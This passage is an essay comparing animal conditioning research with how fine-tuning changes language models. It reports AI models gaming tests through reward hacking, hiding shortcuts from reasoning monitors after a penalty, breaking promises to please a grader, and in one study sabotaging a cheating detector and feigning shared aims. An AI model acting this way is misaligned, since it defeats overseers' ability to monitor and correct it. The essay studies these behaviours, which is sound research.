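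Even on easy problems, reward was not always more effective than supervised training. When the supervised stage used all the available solutions, about 23 per problem, it raised pass@32 more than reward did. Training on varied good examples can apparently widen the range of solutions a model can find more than training on its own attempts does.

### Copying a model and opening it

A psychologist comparing two kinds of training has to use different rats for each and hope that the two groups are alike on average. An AI researcher can copy one model exactly, train the copies differently and compare every parameter. Neuroscientists can switch off part of a rat's brain, but they have no exact copy of that rat to test in the same way.

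In *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, Rajani, Gema and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on the same model and the same mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning brought small gains in mathematics, while supervised fine-tuning brought larger gains but did more damage to other abilities. Supervised fine-tuning also changed the parameters more, including those in middle layers that the researchers suspected held factual knowledge. They tested this by freezing parts of the model during training, but the results were inconclusive, as scores rose on one knowledge test and fell on others. They describe their evidence as preliminary.

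Parameters are hard to interpret individually. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, instead looked at features, patterns in a model's internal activity that often correspond to something recognisable, such as a line break. A tool called a sparse autoencoder finds these patterns by learning to rebuild the activity from a small number of them at a time. If researchers train a separate autoencoder for each stage of training, they can't easily match the features of one stage to those of the next. Du and colleagues trained a single autoencoder on activity from all stages and then kept it fixed. They could then measure the change in each feature f as

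Δ_f = ā_f(T) − ā_f(0)

where ā_f(0) is its average strength before reinforcement learning and ā_f(T) its average strength at the end.

In the main model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, only about ten of the 12,288 features changed substantially. The largest changes were more than four times as big near the output as in the early layers. The features that grew stronger responded to arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks and the starts of new steps, while some of those that grew weaker responded to the objects and units in a problem.

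To find out whether these changes caused the higher score, Du and colleagues added the strengthened features to the original model's activity as it wrote:

x′ = x + α Σ d_f

Here x is the activity at one layer, d_f is the direction that represents feature f, and α sets the strength of the change. This method is called steering. The researchers scored the answers in three ways because the reward required a correct answer inside a particular pair of tags.

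| | Correct and in tags | Correct in any form | In tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Original model with steering (α = 10) | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Most of the early gain came from the tags. If training had left the model's mathematical ability unchanged and only made it use tags 53.3% of the time, the score in the first column would still have risen to about 15%. The small rise in the middle column is within the margin of error. Steering reproduced the whole effect without changing the parameters, while adding random directions did not, and doubling the steering strength to α = 20 ruined the answers.

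Longer training gave a different result. After about 2,000 more steps, the model gave the correct answer in any form 40.8% of the time, compared with 30.0% for the original model in the same test. About 86% of the strengthening of features happened in the first 50 steps, while reasoning improved gradually. A researcher who stops training early may therefore conclude that reward teaches only format, and miss some later improvement in mathematics.

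Du and colleagues also found a small group of features that the model needs for arithmetic. Removing them from the trained model lowered its GSM8K score from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a similar group of formatting features made almost no difference. But boosting the arithmetic features in the untrained model recovered only about 6 of the 34 points that reinforcement learning had added. These features stayed active throughout the trained model's answers but faded during the untrained model's. The untrained model resembles the imaginary one that could do each step of a long multiplication but always lost its place, and it is just as debatable here whether training changed the machinery.

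These findings have several limits. The original model had already had some fine-tuning, so we can infer little from the experiment about what reward does to a true base model. The autoencoder missed about half of the variation in the model's activity, and that half could contain a new procedure. The formatting pattern also appeared in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, but the tests that removed features from those models were inconclusive. All the training was in mathematics, where a program can check the answer and the required format is easy to separate from the reasoning.

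## Suppressing a behaviour and erasing it

Developers also use fine-tuning to stop behaviours, such as flattering users or cheating on programming tests. When a behaviour stops, the training may have removed whatever produced it, or may have left that in place and only suppressed the behaviour. Psychologists faced the same problem with rats that had learned to press a lever for food. When pressing no longer produced food, the rats pressed less and less, a decline called extinction.

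The equation for habit growth given earlier treats extinction as erasure. Without food, the highest strength the reward can support (λ) is 0, so

ΔV = β(0 − V) = −βV

With β at 0.2, a habit of strength 1 falls to 0.8 after one unrewarded trial, 0.64 after two, and about 0.01 after 20. The equation predicts that by then the rat will be no different from one that never learned to press. *The computational nature of memory modification* calls this prediction the main weakness of the Rescorla-Wagner model, a later theory with the same kind of equation, because extinguished responses come back too easily to have been erased.

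### How stopped responses return

After Ivan Pavlov had extinguished a dog's salivation to a signal, the dog salivated to it again if he waited a while before the next test. *Common neurocircuitry mediating drug and fear relapse in preclinical models* credits him with the first report of this effect, called spontaneous recovery. According to the equation, V can't rise during the wait, because nothing happens then.

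A single reminder can also bring a response back, which psychologists call reinstatement. Goode, Kim and Maren (2015), in *Reversible Inactivation of the Bed Nucleus of the Stria Terminalis Prevents Reinstatement*, taught rats to fear a sound by pairing it with a shock, then played the sound alone until the fear faded. A shock without the sound then revived the fear of the sound, although it gave the rats no new evidence that the two went together. Temporarily switching off one small brain region prevented this, but did not prevent fear from returning in a new setting, so the two effects probably have partly different causes.

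Renewal is the return of a response in a new setting. Bouton, Todd and colleagues (2011) studied it in *Renewal after the extinction of free operant behavior*, using 32 hungry rats and two sets of boxes. One set had diagonal stripes and smelled of pine cleaner, and the other had plain walls, an uneven floor and a lemon smell. The researchers varied which set they used for training, so below, A means the box a rat trained in and B means the other.

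Each rat spent half an hour a day in box A for five days, where pressing a lever earned a pellet about every 30 seconds on average. Half the rats then had four daily sessions without food in box A, and the other half had them in box B. On the last day, every rat had ten minutes with the lever in each box, again without food and about an hour apart. Half of each group started in A and half in B.

Rats that had gone through extinction in B pressed more than ten times as much when they returned to A. Rats that had gone through extinction in A, where they had earned all their pellets, also pressed 67.2% more in B. The first increase could have happened because A reminded the rats of food, but that doesn't explain the second. Leaving the place where the food had stopped was enough to revive some of the pressing.

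Three more experiments tested how general the effect was. The table includes results from all but the last.

| Training | Extinction | New test | Rats that pressed more in the new test than in the extinction box |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | 16 of 16 |
| A | A | B | 16 of 16 |
| A | A, with three times as many sessions | B | 14 of 16 |
| A | B | C, a third box | 15 of 16 |

Tripling the number of extinction sessions made the rats press less in both boxes but did not detectably weaken renewal. In the last experiment, some rats made four extra visits to box A, with no lever or food there, for every extinction session in B. These visits should have weakened any expectation of food in A, yet all the rats still pressed more there.

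In *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, Bouton describes extinction as learning to withhold a response in a particular setting. Suppose training in box A gives lever-pressing a strength of 1, and extinction in box B adds an inhibition of 0.9 that works only there. The rat then presses with a strength of 0.1 in B and 1 in A, although the original habit has not changed. In the actual experiment, rats moved to B for extinction pressed less than those that stayed in A, so the habit itself also depended somewhat on the box. This may be why renewal, the return of pressing outside the extinction box, was weaker in B than in A.

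Renewal matters for treating addiction because a patient who stops taking a drug in a clinic then has to go home. *Renewal and reacquisition of substance-associated relapse* compares this patient to a rat that goes through extinction in one box and then returns to the box where it learned to take the drug.

### Punished responses

In 1938, Skinner tested Thorndike's early claim that punishment weakens a habit. He used a lever that slapped a rat's paw when the rat pressed it at the start of extinction. The rats pressed less while the slaps continued. Once the slaps stopped, they pressed more again, and eventually pressed about as many times in total as unpunished rats. Skinner concluded that punishment had only suppressed the response temporarily.

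Estes (1967), in *Outline of a Theory of Punishment*, points out that Skinner had used a very mild punishment. In his own experiments, published in 1944, Estes used electric shocks. One group of rats first spent one hour pressing a bar for food, and another group spent five hours. The food then stopped, and for 40 minutes every press brought a shock. A control group with one hour of training also went 40 minutes without food but received no shocks. All the rats then had four daily one-hour sessions with neither food nor shocks.

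The control rats pressed less each day. The punished rats pressed very little during the shocks, then partly recovered. Those with one hour of training eventually pressed as much as the controls, and those with five hours pressed more. The five-hour group had trained five times as long as the controls, so its result doesn't show that shocks increased pressing. But if shocks had simply weakened the habit faster, the one-hour group should have kept pressing less than the controls.

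Estes thought the shocks had made the rats afraid of the box, and that this fear interrupted whatever they were doing. He tested this by removing the bar after the punishment and leaving some rats in the box for two one-hour periods, so that their fear could fade. When he put the bar back, these rats recovered much faster than rats that had spent the time elsewhere. Shocks unrelated to pressing suppressed it in much the same way.

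Skinner's conclusion does not hold for all punishments. Estes acknowledged that long and severe punishment could delay recovery indefinitely. Solomon (1964) describes how, as experimenters increased the shock from 0.1 to 4 milliamperes, the outcome changed from temporary suppression with full recovery to complete suppression with no recovery. In *Punishment Inhibits an Instrumental Response in Hooded Rats* (1962), rats had still not resumed pressing two weeks after punishment. When the experimenters then extended the time without food from 23 hours to as much as 71, only one of the four rats pressed again. That rat had clearly kept the response, but the other three may have lost it or may just have been too frightened to use it.

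*Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment* reports that punished responses also return when an animal goes back to the setting where it learned them. It adds that the two procedures differ in an important way, because extinction removes the reward, while a punished response can still earn it along with the punishment.

### Does an easy return prove that nothing was erased?

The argument from renewal is strong but limited. Bouton's rats received no food during the tests, so the tests could not have taught them to press. Whatever they needed for pressing must have survived extinction.

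A rat can relearn a habit faster even if only part of the habit survived extinction. Suppose a rat presses only when its habit strength is above 0.4, and extinction has reduced that strength from 1 to 0.3, so it no longer presses. With a β of 0.2, one rewarded trial raises the strength to 0.44 and the rat presses again, even though it had lost 70% of the habit. A rat starting from 0 would need three trials.

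Fast retraining is also weaker evidence than renewal because the rat can learn during retraining. A previously trained rat knows where pellets arrive and is used to the box, so it may learn any response there quickly. *Reward-enhanced encoding improves relearning of forgotten associations* describes another explanation from animal research, in which the old signal revives the memory of the reward and the resulting arousal speeds up learning. This requires a surviving memory of the reward, but not necessarily of the response. A researcher could check by teaching the rat a new response in the same box. If it learns the new response as fast as it relearns the old one, fast relearning is weak evidence that any of the old response remained.

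The opposite inference, that a behaviour is gone because it did not return, is no safer. *A novelty-retrieval-extinction paradigm leads to persistent attenuation of remote fear memories* reports a procedure with a lasting effect in mice. Thirty days after the mice had learned to fear a sound, they spent five minutes in an unfamiliar open area. Two hours later they had a modified extinction session that included a reminder of the sound. Their fear didn't return after a delay, in a new setting or after a reminder shock. The procedure may have erased the fear or produced unusually durable inhibition.

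### What fine-tuning leaves behind

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Samyak Jain and colleagues looked for such remains in small models trained on artificial tasks, such as counting how often a letter appears in a string. When a model seemed to have lost an ability after fine-tuning, they usually found the old procedure still there, with a small transformation, which they called a wrapper, added on top. The ability came back after a little further training on a related task. For simple tasks and small models, this supports the machinery claim, that fine-tuning leaves a model's procedures alone. It doesn't show how often the same happens in a large model, where nobody can list the procedures.

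In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues studied larger models and found that safety training could be shallow in another sense. They compared safety-trained models with their base models, token by token, on harmful requests, and found the biggest differences in the first few tokens of the answer. Even a base model will usually continue refusing if its answer starts with a refusal, so training can make a model much safer by changing little more than the opening. The opening "Okay" had a similar effect on mathematics in the experiment by Wang and colleagues.

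Qi and colleagues also trained a model on examples in which an answer starts badly and then turns into a refusal. This changed the model's behaviour later in its answers too, and made its safety training harder to undo. So the shallowness came at least partly from the training examples and is not an unavoidable limit of fine-tuning.

Jiaming Ji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models tend to go back towards what they learned in pretraining. They treat a model as a way of compressing text, since text that a model predicts well takes less space to store. Under simplifying assumptions, they derive that new training changes a model's fit to each earlier set of data in inverse proportion to the size of that set. If pretraining used 10,000 times as much text as fine-tuning, the model's fit to the fine-tuning text would change about 10,000 times as fast as its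 fit to the pretraining text.

In one experiment, models learned to write positive film reviews and were then trained on negative ones. The more positive reviews a model had trained on, the faster its score for positive writing fell at first. The score also fell faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining. Estes had similarly found that behaviour was harder to suppress in rats with more food training. But a model that starts with a higher score also has more to lose. In the simple equation, a strength of 0.9 loses 0.18 on the first unrewarded trial and a strength of 0.5 loses only 0.1, so part of the effect may not need a special tendency to return to pretraining.

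Unlike the Brelands' raccoons, these models reverted to their earlier behaviour only when researchers trained them in the opposite direction. Spontaneous recovery has no close counterpart either, because a rat's brain changes while it waits in its cage, whereas a model's parameters stay the same until someone changes them. Renewal is the better comparison, because a model may receive a kind of request its safety training did not cover.

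### Training that lasts

Bruce Lee and colleagues ran a nearly ideal test of whether fast relearning shows that something of an earlier ability survived. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), they started with a model that could add, subtract, multiply and divide. They trained it to give the same outputs as another model that had learned only to add and subtract. The two models then behaved almost identically, but when the researchers trained both to multiply and divide, the one that could originally do so learned much faster.

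General readiness probably doesn't explain this, since both models could do other arithmetic but could no longer multiply. The first model had probably kept something specific in its parameters that its outputs no longer showed. Anyone who says training changed "only" the outputs has to point to an internal fact of this kind.

The researchers also trained a new network, with random parameters, on the same outputs. It learned multiplication and division about as slowly as the model that had never known them, so copying the behaviour into a new network did not copy the hidden remains of the skill. This procedure is impossible with a rat and takes a lot of compute with a large model. Lee and colleagues therefore also tested a version that needs less compute, in which they partly damaged the old parameters before retraining, and found that more damage made the removal more lasting.

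Developers can also keep a model from acquiring unwanted knowledge by leaving the material out of pretraining. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues did this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) with models of 6.9 billion parameters, filtering out text about a dangerous area of biology. The filtered models resisted later training on that subject more than ten times as well as models given safeguards after pretraining, without noticeable harm to their other abilities. However, they could still use information about it when it appeared in a prompt.

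It is less clear how to apply this to habits such as cheating or flattery, which a model can pick up from many kinds of text or discover during reinforcement learning. More extensive training may help. In 2026, OpenAI researchers rewarded a model for broadly beneficial traits and found that it became harder to push into harmful behaviour. But even if the new behaviour lasts, the model may still have an old aim behind it.

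### When the penalty fell on the reasoning

Training sometimes suppresses the signs of a behaviour while the behaviour continues. Developers read models' written reasoning, often with the help of other models, to look for misconduct. One example is reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut, such as writing the expected test results into a program instead of making it work.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a small training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any model that Google released. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

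The model's open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared in its reasoning, fell by 61% during training. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning might have concluded that the model was giving up shortcuts.

Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts in a batch of tasks at the start, and the actual number rose by 26%, as the signs did.

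| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts the reasoning mentioned | 888 | 801 |
| Shortcuts the reasoning did not mention | 112 | 459 |
| All shortcuts | 1,000 | 1,260 |

On this assumption, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while openly mentioned ones fell by only about 10%. The 61% drop in hacking-related terms is therefore much larger than the drop in open shortcuts. The model may have used fewer of these words each time it mentioned a shortcut, or may have stopped discussing shortcuts that it considered but didn't take.

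Suppose that passing the tests earns 1 point, and that a shortcut loses 0.8 points if the grader notices it in the reasoning. An openly discussed shortcut then scores 0.2, while an unmentioned one scores 1, the same as an honest solution. Training therefore favours unmentioned shortcuts over openly discussed ones, even if the model has no intention to deceive.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty on the reasoning, not longer training alone, caused the drop in the main run. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

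The training run resembles punishment more than extinction, since shortcuts could presumably still earn the reward for passing the tests. But Estes's rats pressed the lever less while the shocks continued, whereas Google's model took more shortcuts while the penalty applied and wrote less about them. The training therefore mainly suppressed the evidence developers would use to detect the problem.

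Other developers have made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of the written reasoning to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. Exposure alone does not show how much the models' reasoning changed, so Google's before-and-after figures are useful.

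A model can also learn to leave its cheating out of its reasoning without being penalised for mentioning it. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports training a model with the common penalty for moving away from the original model. The model learned to cheat while its reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. The original model probably rarely said it was about to cheat, so the penalty favoured reasoning that resembled the original's, while the reward for passing tests favoured cheating.

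## Whether training instils values or selects among them

The claim that training changes how a model talks but not what it aims at is hard to test, because two models can behave alike while pursuing different goals. Psychologists had the same difficulty with rats, which may press a lever because they expect food and want it, or because earlier rewards have made pressing automatic. In 1981 two Cambridge psychologists published a way to distinguish goal-directed pressing from habit.

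### Pressing for food the rat no longer wants

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) gave hungry rats two kinds of food, one that they earned by pressing a lever and one that they got whatever they did. They then taught one group to dislike the earned food and a control group to dislike the free food. They did this by injecting lithium chloride, which made the rats ill after eating, according to *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005). When the rats had the lever again, pressing it no longer produced food. Those that disliked the earned food pressed less than those that disliked the free food.

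Psychologists call this a devaluation test. The rats get no food during the test, so they can't learn from it that pressing now brings something nasty. To press less, a rat has to combine two things it learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is bad. The control rats had also been ill, so a general effect of illness can't explain the result. If food had only strengthened a connection between the lever and pressing, making the rats dislike the food afterwards should not have changed how much they pressed.

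Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, call behaviour goal-directed if it reflects knowledge of what the action brings about and the animal wants that result at the time. One way to test for that knowledge is to make food equally available whether or not a rat presses a lever. A rat that presses in order to get food should then press less.

After long training, rats often keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* credits Adams with discovering this effect, which psychologists usually take as the sign of a habit. The effect is less dependable than textbooks suggest. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* notes that some animal experiments have not reproduced it, and *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts to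 produce it in people.

A rat that keeps pressing a lever after its reward has been devalued may still have a goal. Balleine and Dickinson found that after one bout of illness, rats kept pressing for a sugar solution until they tasted it again and found it unpleasant. Robert Rescorla found that rats cut back without the second taste. Experiments from 2005 explain part of the disagreement. Thirsty rats had to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get the solution. Illness straight after the session reduced the second action, but not the first, in the next day's test. When the experimenters let rats taste the solution again before the test, the first action declined as well. So an animal can dislike an outcome without that dislike affecting everything it does to get it. *The evaluation of devaluation* adds that in studies of people, experimenters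 can mistake a goal for a habit if they haven't reduced the reward's value enough.

Passing the test doesn't prove that the rat plans, either. *Predictive representations* (2024) points out that the successor representation can pass it. In the earlier maze example, the correct alley had a value of 0.9 when the food was worth 1. If illness changes the food's worth to −1, the alley's value becomes −0.9 at once, even though the learner only multiplies a stored number by a new one. The test still shows that the value of the outcome affects behaviour, which is enough to separate a goal from a habit.

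### The nearest test for a language model

To run such a test on a language model, researchers must first guess which outcome its behaviour serves, such as the user's benefit or a high score. They must then change that outcome's value, or its connection to the behaviour, without rewarding or punishing the behaviour itself. The model has to act on the change, not just repeat it when asked. A second copy of the model needs a comparable change that should have a different effect, like the aversion to the free food.

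A model may treat a prompt as false or as a test, so prompting may be an unreliable way to make the change, even though it seems the easiest. Researchers also cannot rely on reading the model's reasoning, because training can change what a model writes about shortcuts without making it take fewer, as Google's accidental penalty showed.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) is the closest equivalent so far. It tests whether models seek the approval of the grader, the automated process that scores their answers. The researchers wrote thousands of fictional articles, memos and textbooks describing what the grader rewards, and fine-tuned a model on them as if they were ordinary pretraining text. The documents never showed a model acting on this information.

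In their first experiments the behaviour was a harmless matter of programming style. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while users prefer explicit loops. Another copy learned the reverse. The measure is

Δ = logit R₁ − logit R₂

where R₁ is how often the first copy uses comprehensions, R₂ is how often the second does, and logit p means ln(p/(1 − p)). A positive Δ means that the model follows the grader over the user. The opposition between the two parties matters because a model that learns only of the grader's taste may assume that users share it, and write comprehensions to please them.

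To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please a known party: the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

They then applied it to honesty. In one task, a model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but the task later turns out to be impossible to finish without it. The models were copies of OpenAI's o3 that the company had saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

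| Copy of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The early copy's odds of breaking a promise were roughly twice as high when it learned that the grader rewards finishing the task as when it learned that the grader rewards honesty. The same difference multiplied the late copy's odds by about 68. Much of the late copy's honesty therefore depended on what it thought the grader rewarded.

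The later copy might simply have remembered the documents better. In the coding tests, however, the gaps between parties other than the grader stayed small throughout training, which is evidence against a general improvement in memory. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a model with no preference between users and leadership would show no gap however well it remembered. Training on documents may also change more than beliefs. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list that followed the paper, says that nobody has broadly compared the models on unrelated prompts before and after this training.

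Højmark and colleagues' documents changed which behaviour earns approval but not the value of approval, which is like moving the rat's food to a different lever without spoiling it. The results show that a model's behaviour can depend on its beliefs about the consequences, which is Dolan and Dayan's first condition. A fuller equivalent of devaluation would teach the model that approval no longer leads to anything, for example because graders have lost all influence over its future. A model that wanted approval only as a means should then stop seeking it. The list of unsolved problems includes this experiment.

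Models can have something like habits too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that cheats by always marking difficult tests to be skipped, without any reasoning about rewards. Such a model should keep doing this whatever it learns about the grader.

Looking inside a model can't replace the behavioural test. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) studied agents that moved around a grid or used a shopping website, and found that the agents could encode which action would lead to a better result without reliably choosing it. Finding an outcome's value encoded in a model's activity is therefore weak evidence that the model aims at that outcome.

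### The persona selection model

Højmark and colleagues' test can detect an aim but doesn't show where it came from. The most developed answer from those who think training selects among existing values is Marks and colleagues' persona selection model, which has four premises.

1. To predict text by and about people, a base model has to track what they believe, want and intend. In one of the examples, Linda asks David for a reference without knowing that he wants the same job. A plausible next sentence depends on David's hidden motive.
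2. A conversation with a chatbot is also a text with a character in it, called the Assistant. Post-training changes what the model predicts about this character, using what it already learned about others.
3. Each training example serves as evidence about the Assistant. If developers reward answer y to request x, the Assistant becomes more like the sort of character who would say y in reply to x.
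4. The Assistant's traits then largely explain what the chatbot does, including in situations unlike the training.

In its strictest form, the third premise is Bayes' rule:

P(c | x, y) ∝ P(c) · P(y | x, c)

P(c) is the probability that the Assistant is character c, and P(y | x, c) is the probability that character c would give answer y. Marks and colleagues think real fine-tuning does more than this, but the formula helps explain several results below.

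Their behavioural evidence consists mostly of behaviour that nobody would have rewarded in training. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When the researchers started one of Claude Opus 4's answers with words about hiding a secret goal, it continued with "making paperclips", the stock example of a runaway AI's goal. These cases show that a model draws on human and fictional characters for its words. They are weaker evidence that a stable character governs its actions, and in the paperclip case the researchers had supplied the idea of a secret goal.

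Evidence from inside the models is more direct. Autoencoders trained on a base model's activity usually work on the fine-tuned version as well, so the two share most of their features. Christina Lu and colleagues found a direction in models' activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. Pushing a model away from the Assistant along this direction seems to make it stop identifying as an AI assistant. The same direction exists in the corresponding base models, where it appears to represent helpful, professional people. Marks and colleagues caution that features left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case researchers would find mostly old ones. Some features appear only after post-training, though in one study they made up less than 1% of the total.

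### Is there anything behind the persona?

The fourth premise leaves open whether the model has aims apart from the Assistant's. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one end, the language model is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons and might one day stop. They call this the shoggoth view, after a monster in horror fiction. At the other end, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own.

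An intermediate possibility is that post-training builds a simple mechanism for choosing among characters. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system misleads its users even though neither character is dishonest, and a researcher who studied only the characters' values would miss the deception.

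In one relevant experiment, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promises to toss a coin and give the model a task it likes on heads or one it dislikes on tails. They then had the model continue the user's message, so it was predicting the toss rather than answering as the Assistant. In one example it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across fifty versions it favoured whichever result led to the task it preferred, while its base model gave each result a probability of about 50%.

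So post-training changed text outside the Assistant's own lines, which is a problem for anyone who thinks fine-tuning adjusts one character and leaves everything else as it was. Two accounts fit the coin tosses equally well. On the shoggoth view, the model itself has taken on preferences, while on the operating-system view, the Assistant's traits have carried over into the other parts the model writes.

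### Insecure code and hostile answers

If training examples work as evidence about a character, then training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour should produce other kinds too. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) found this in *Emergent Misalignment*, before Marks and colleagues set out their theory. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code containing a security hole that the assistant didn't mention. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions they had selected, about 20% of the answers were hostile or dangerous, including some that said AI should enslave humans. On a broader set of questions, the figure was about 6%. A copy trained on secure code gave almost no such answers.

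Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how this could happen. Suppose the model initially assigns a 99% probability to the Assistant being careful and 1% to it being malicious. Suppose also that a careful character leaves an unannounced security hole in 1% of programs, and a malicious one in 50%. One insecure program then raises the probability of malice to about 34%, and a second raises it to about 96%. Real training changes these probabilities in much smaller steps, and other characters, such as a careless programmer, would also leave holes without wishing to enslave anyone. The formula alone can't explain why malice became so much more probable.

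Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They found a feature that grew more active in the hostile models, and they could increase or reduce the hostility by strengthening or weakening it. In ordinary text, the same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. This is the best single piece of evidence for selection because it connects the new behaviour to something the model had learned from text and shows that the feature affects that behaviour.

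Betley's team supplied the bad code themselves, but *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a model that found its own way to misbehave. The researchers gave a pretrained model documents or prompts describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning in real training environments where they knew it could cheat. Once it had learned to cheat, it also began to do things that nothing in the training rewarded. It cooperated with malicious characters, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool in 12% of attempts.

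Ordinary RLHF on chat conversations then made the model behave well in chat, but not when it worked as an agent on longer tasks. Like Bouton's rats, the model had stopped the old behaviour only in the setting where the new training took place. The study doesn't show how often this happens in normal development, because the researchers chose environments that allowed cheating and told the model how to cheat.

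The starting model also matters. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that after fine-tuning on examples of cheating, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models carry the tendency over to other programming problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models do.

### The same answers under another instruction

Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same insecure programs, but in these examples the user asked for insecure code and explained that it was for a class on computer security. This model learned to write insecure code but did not become hostile.

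In 2025, two groups, led by Daniel Tan and Nevan Wichers, turned this effect into a technique called inoculation prompting. Developers add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour, and leave it out when they use the model. In one of Tan's simplest experiments, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When the researchers kept the same answers but added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts, the model later answered in English, but still in capitals.

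MacDiarmid and colleagues told a model during reinforcement learning that cheating was acceptable in its tasks. The model cheated as much as before, but its broader misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

Bayes' rule also explains these results. If a user has asked for a security hole, a careful character and a malicious one will both supply it, perhaps 95% of the time. The program is then no evidence of malice, and the probability of malice stays at 1%. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which encourages acting, whereas praise for real bullying encourages bullying.

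In these experiments, two models trained on nearly the same outputs later answer unrelated questions differently, so the outputs alone can't have determined what the models learned. Since the training contained no questions about ruling the world, it must also have changed more than the outputs it rewarded.

A follower of Hull could object that the two runs didn't reinforce the same response to the same situation. One model learned to write a security hole when the user wanted ordinary code, and the other when the user asked for one. That is true, and a theory of stimulus and response would predict some difference between them. But to explain where the difference appeared, the follower would have to say how a question about ruling the world resembles a request for ordinary code but not a request for insecure code. The only resemblance anyone has found is that the sort of person who would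 secretly sabotage a program might also want to rule the world. Chomsky raised much the same objection to behaviourist accounts of new sentences.

*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) shows that rewards alone don't determine what a model learns. Two copies of one model received the same rewards during training, but only one copy's rewards depended on its answers. In every such pair, that copy later learned a new task faster. The copies had come to practise different answers, so control over the reward may have had its effect partly through practice. An ordinary evaluation before the new task might not have revealed the difference.

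None of this proves that a model's aims have changed. A model that writes about enslaving humanity could be playing a villain for one answer. The sabotage in MacDiarmid's experiment is better evidence, because it worked against the user in a practical task. Højmark and colleagues add the kind of measurement needed to support a claim about aims. They applied their test to a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. The gap in favour of the grader's preferred programming style rose from 33 percentage points in the original model to 86 in the cheating one. The choice between loops and comprehensions has nothing to do with cheating, so the training seems to have strengthened a general tendency to please the grader. A second model, based on Kimi K2.5, had not learned to cheat as thoroughly and changed much less.

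Højmark and colleagues cite work in which inoculation still led to undesirable behaviour elsewhere. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* predicts that inoculation would slow the growth of grader-pleasing but not stop it, because no training process can reward a model for not trying to earn reward. It might even do harm where the model hadn't noticed that the reward conflicted with the developers' wishes, since the instruction would point the conflict out. The list presents these predictions as questions for others to test.

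### An existing character or a new disposition

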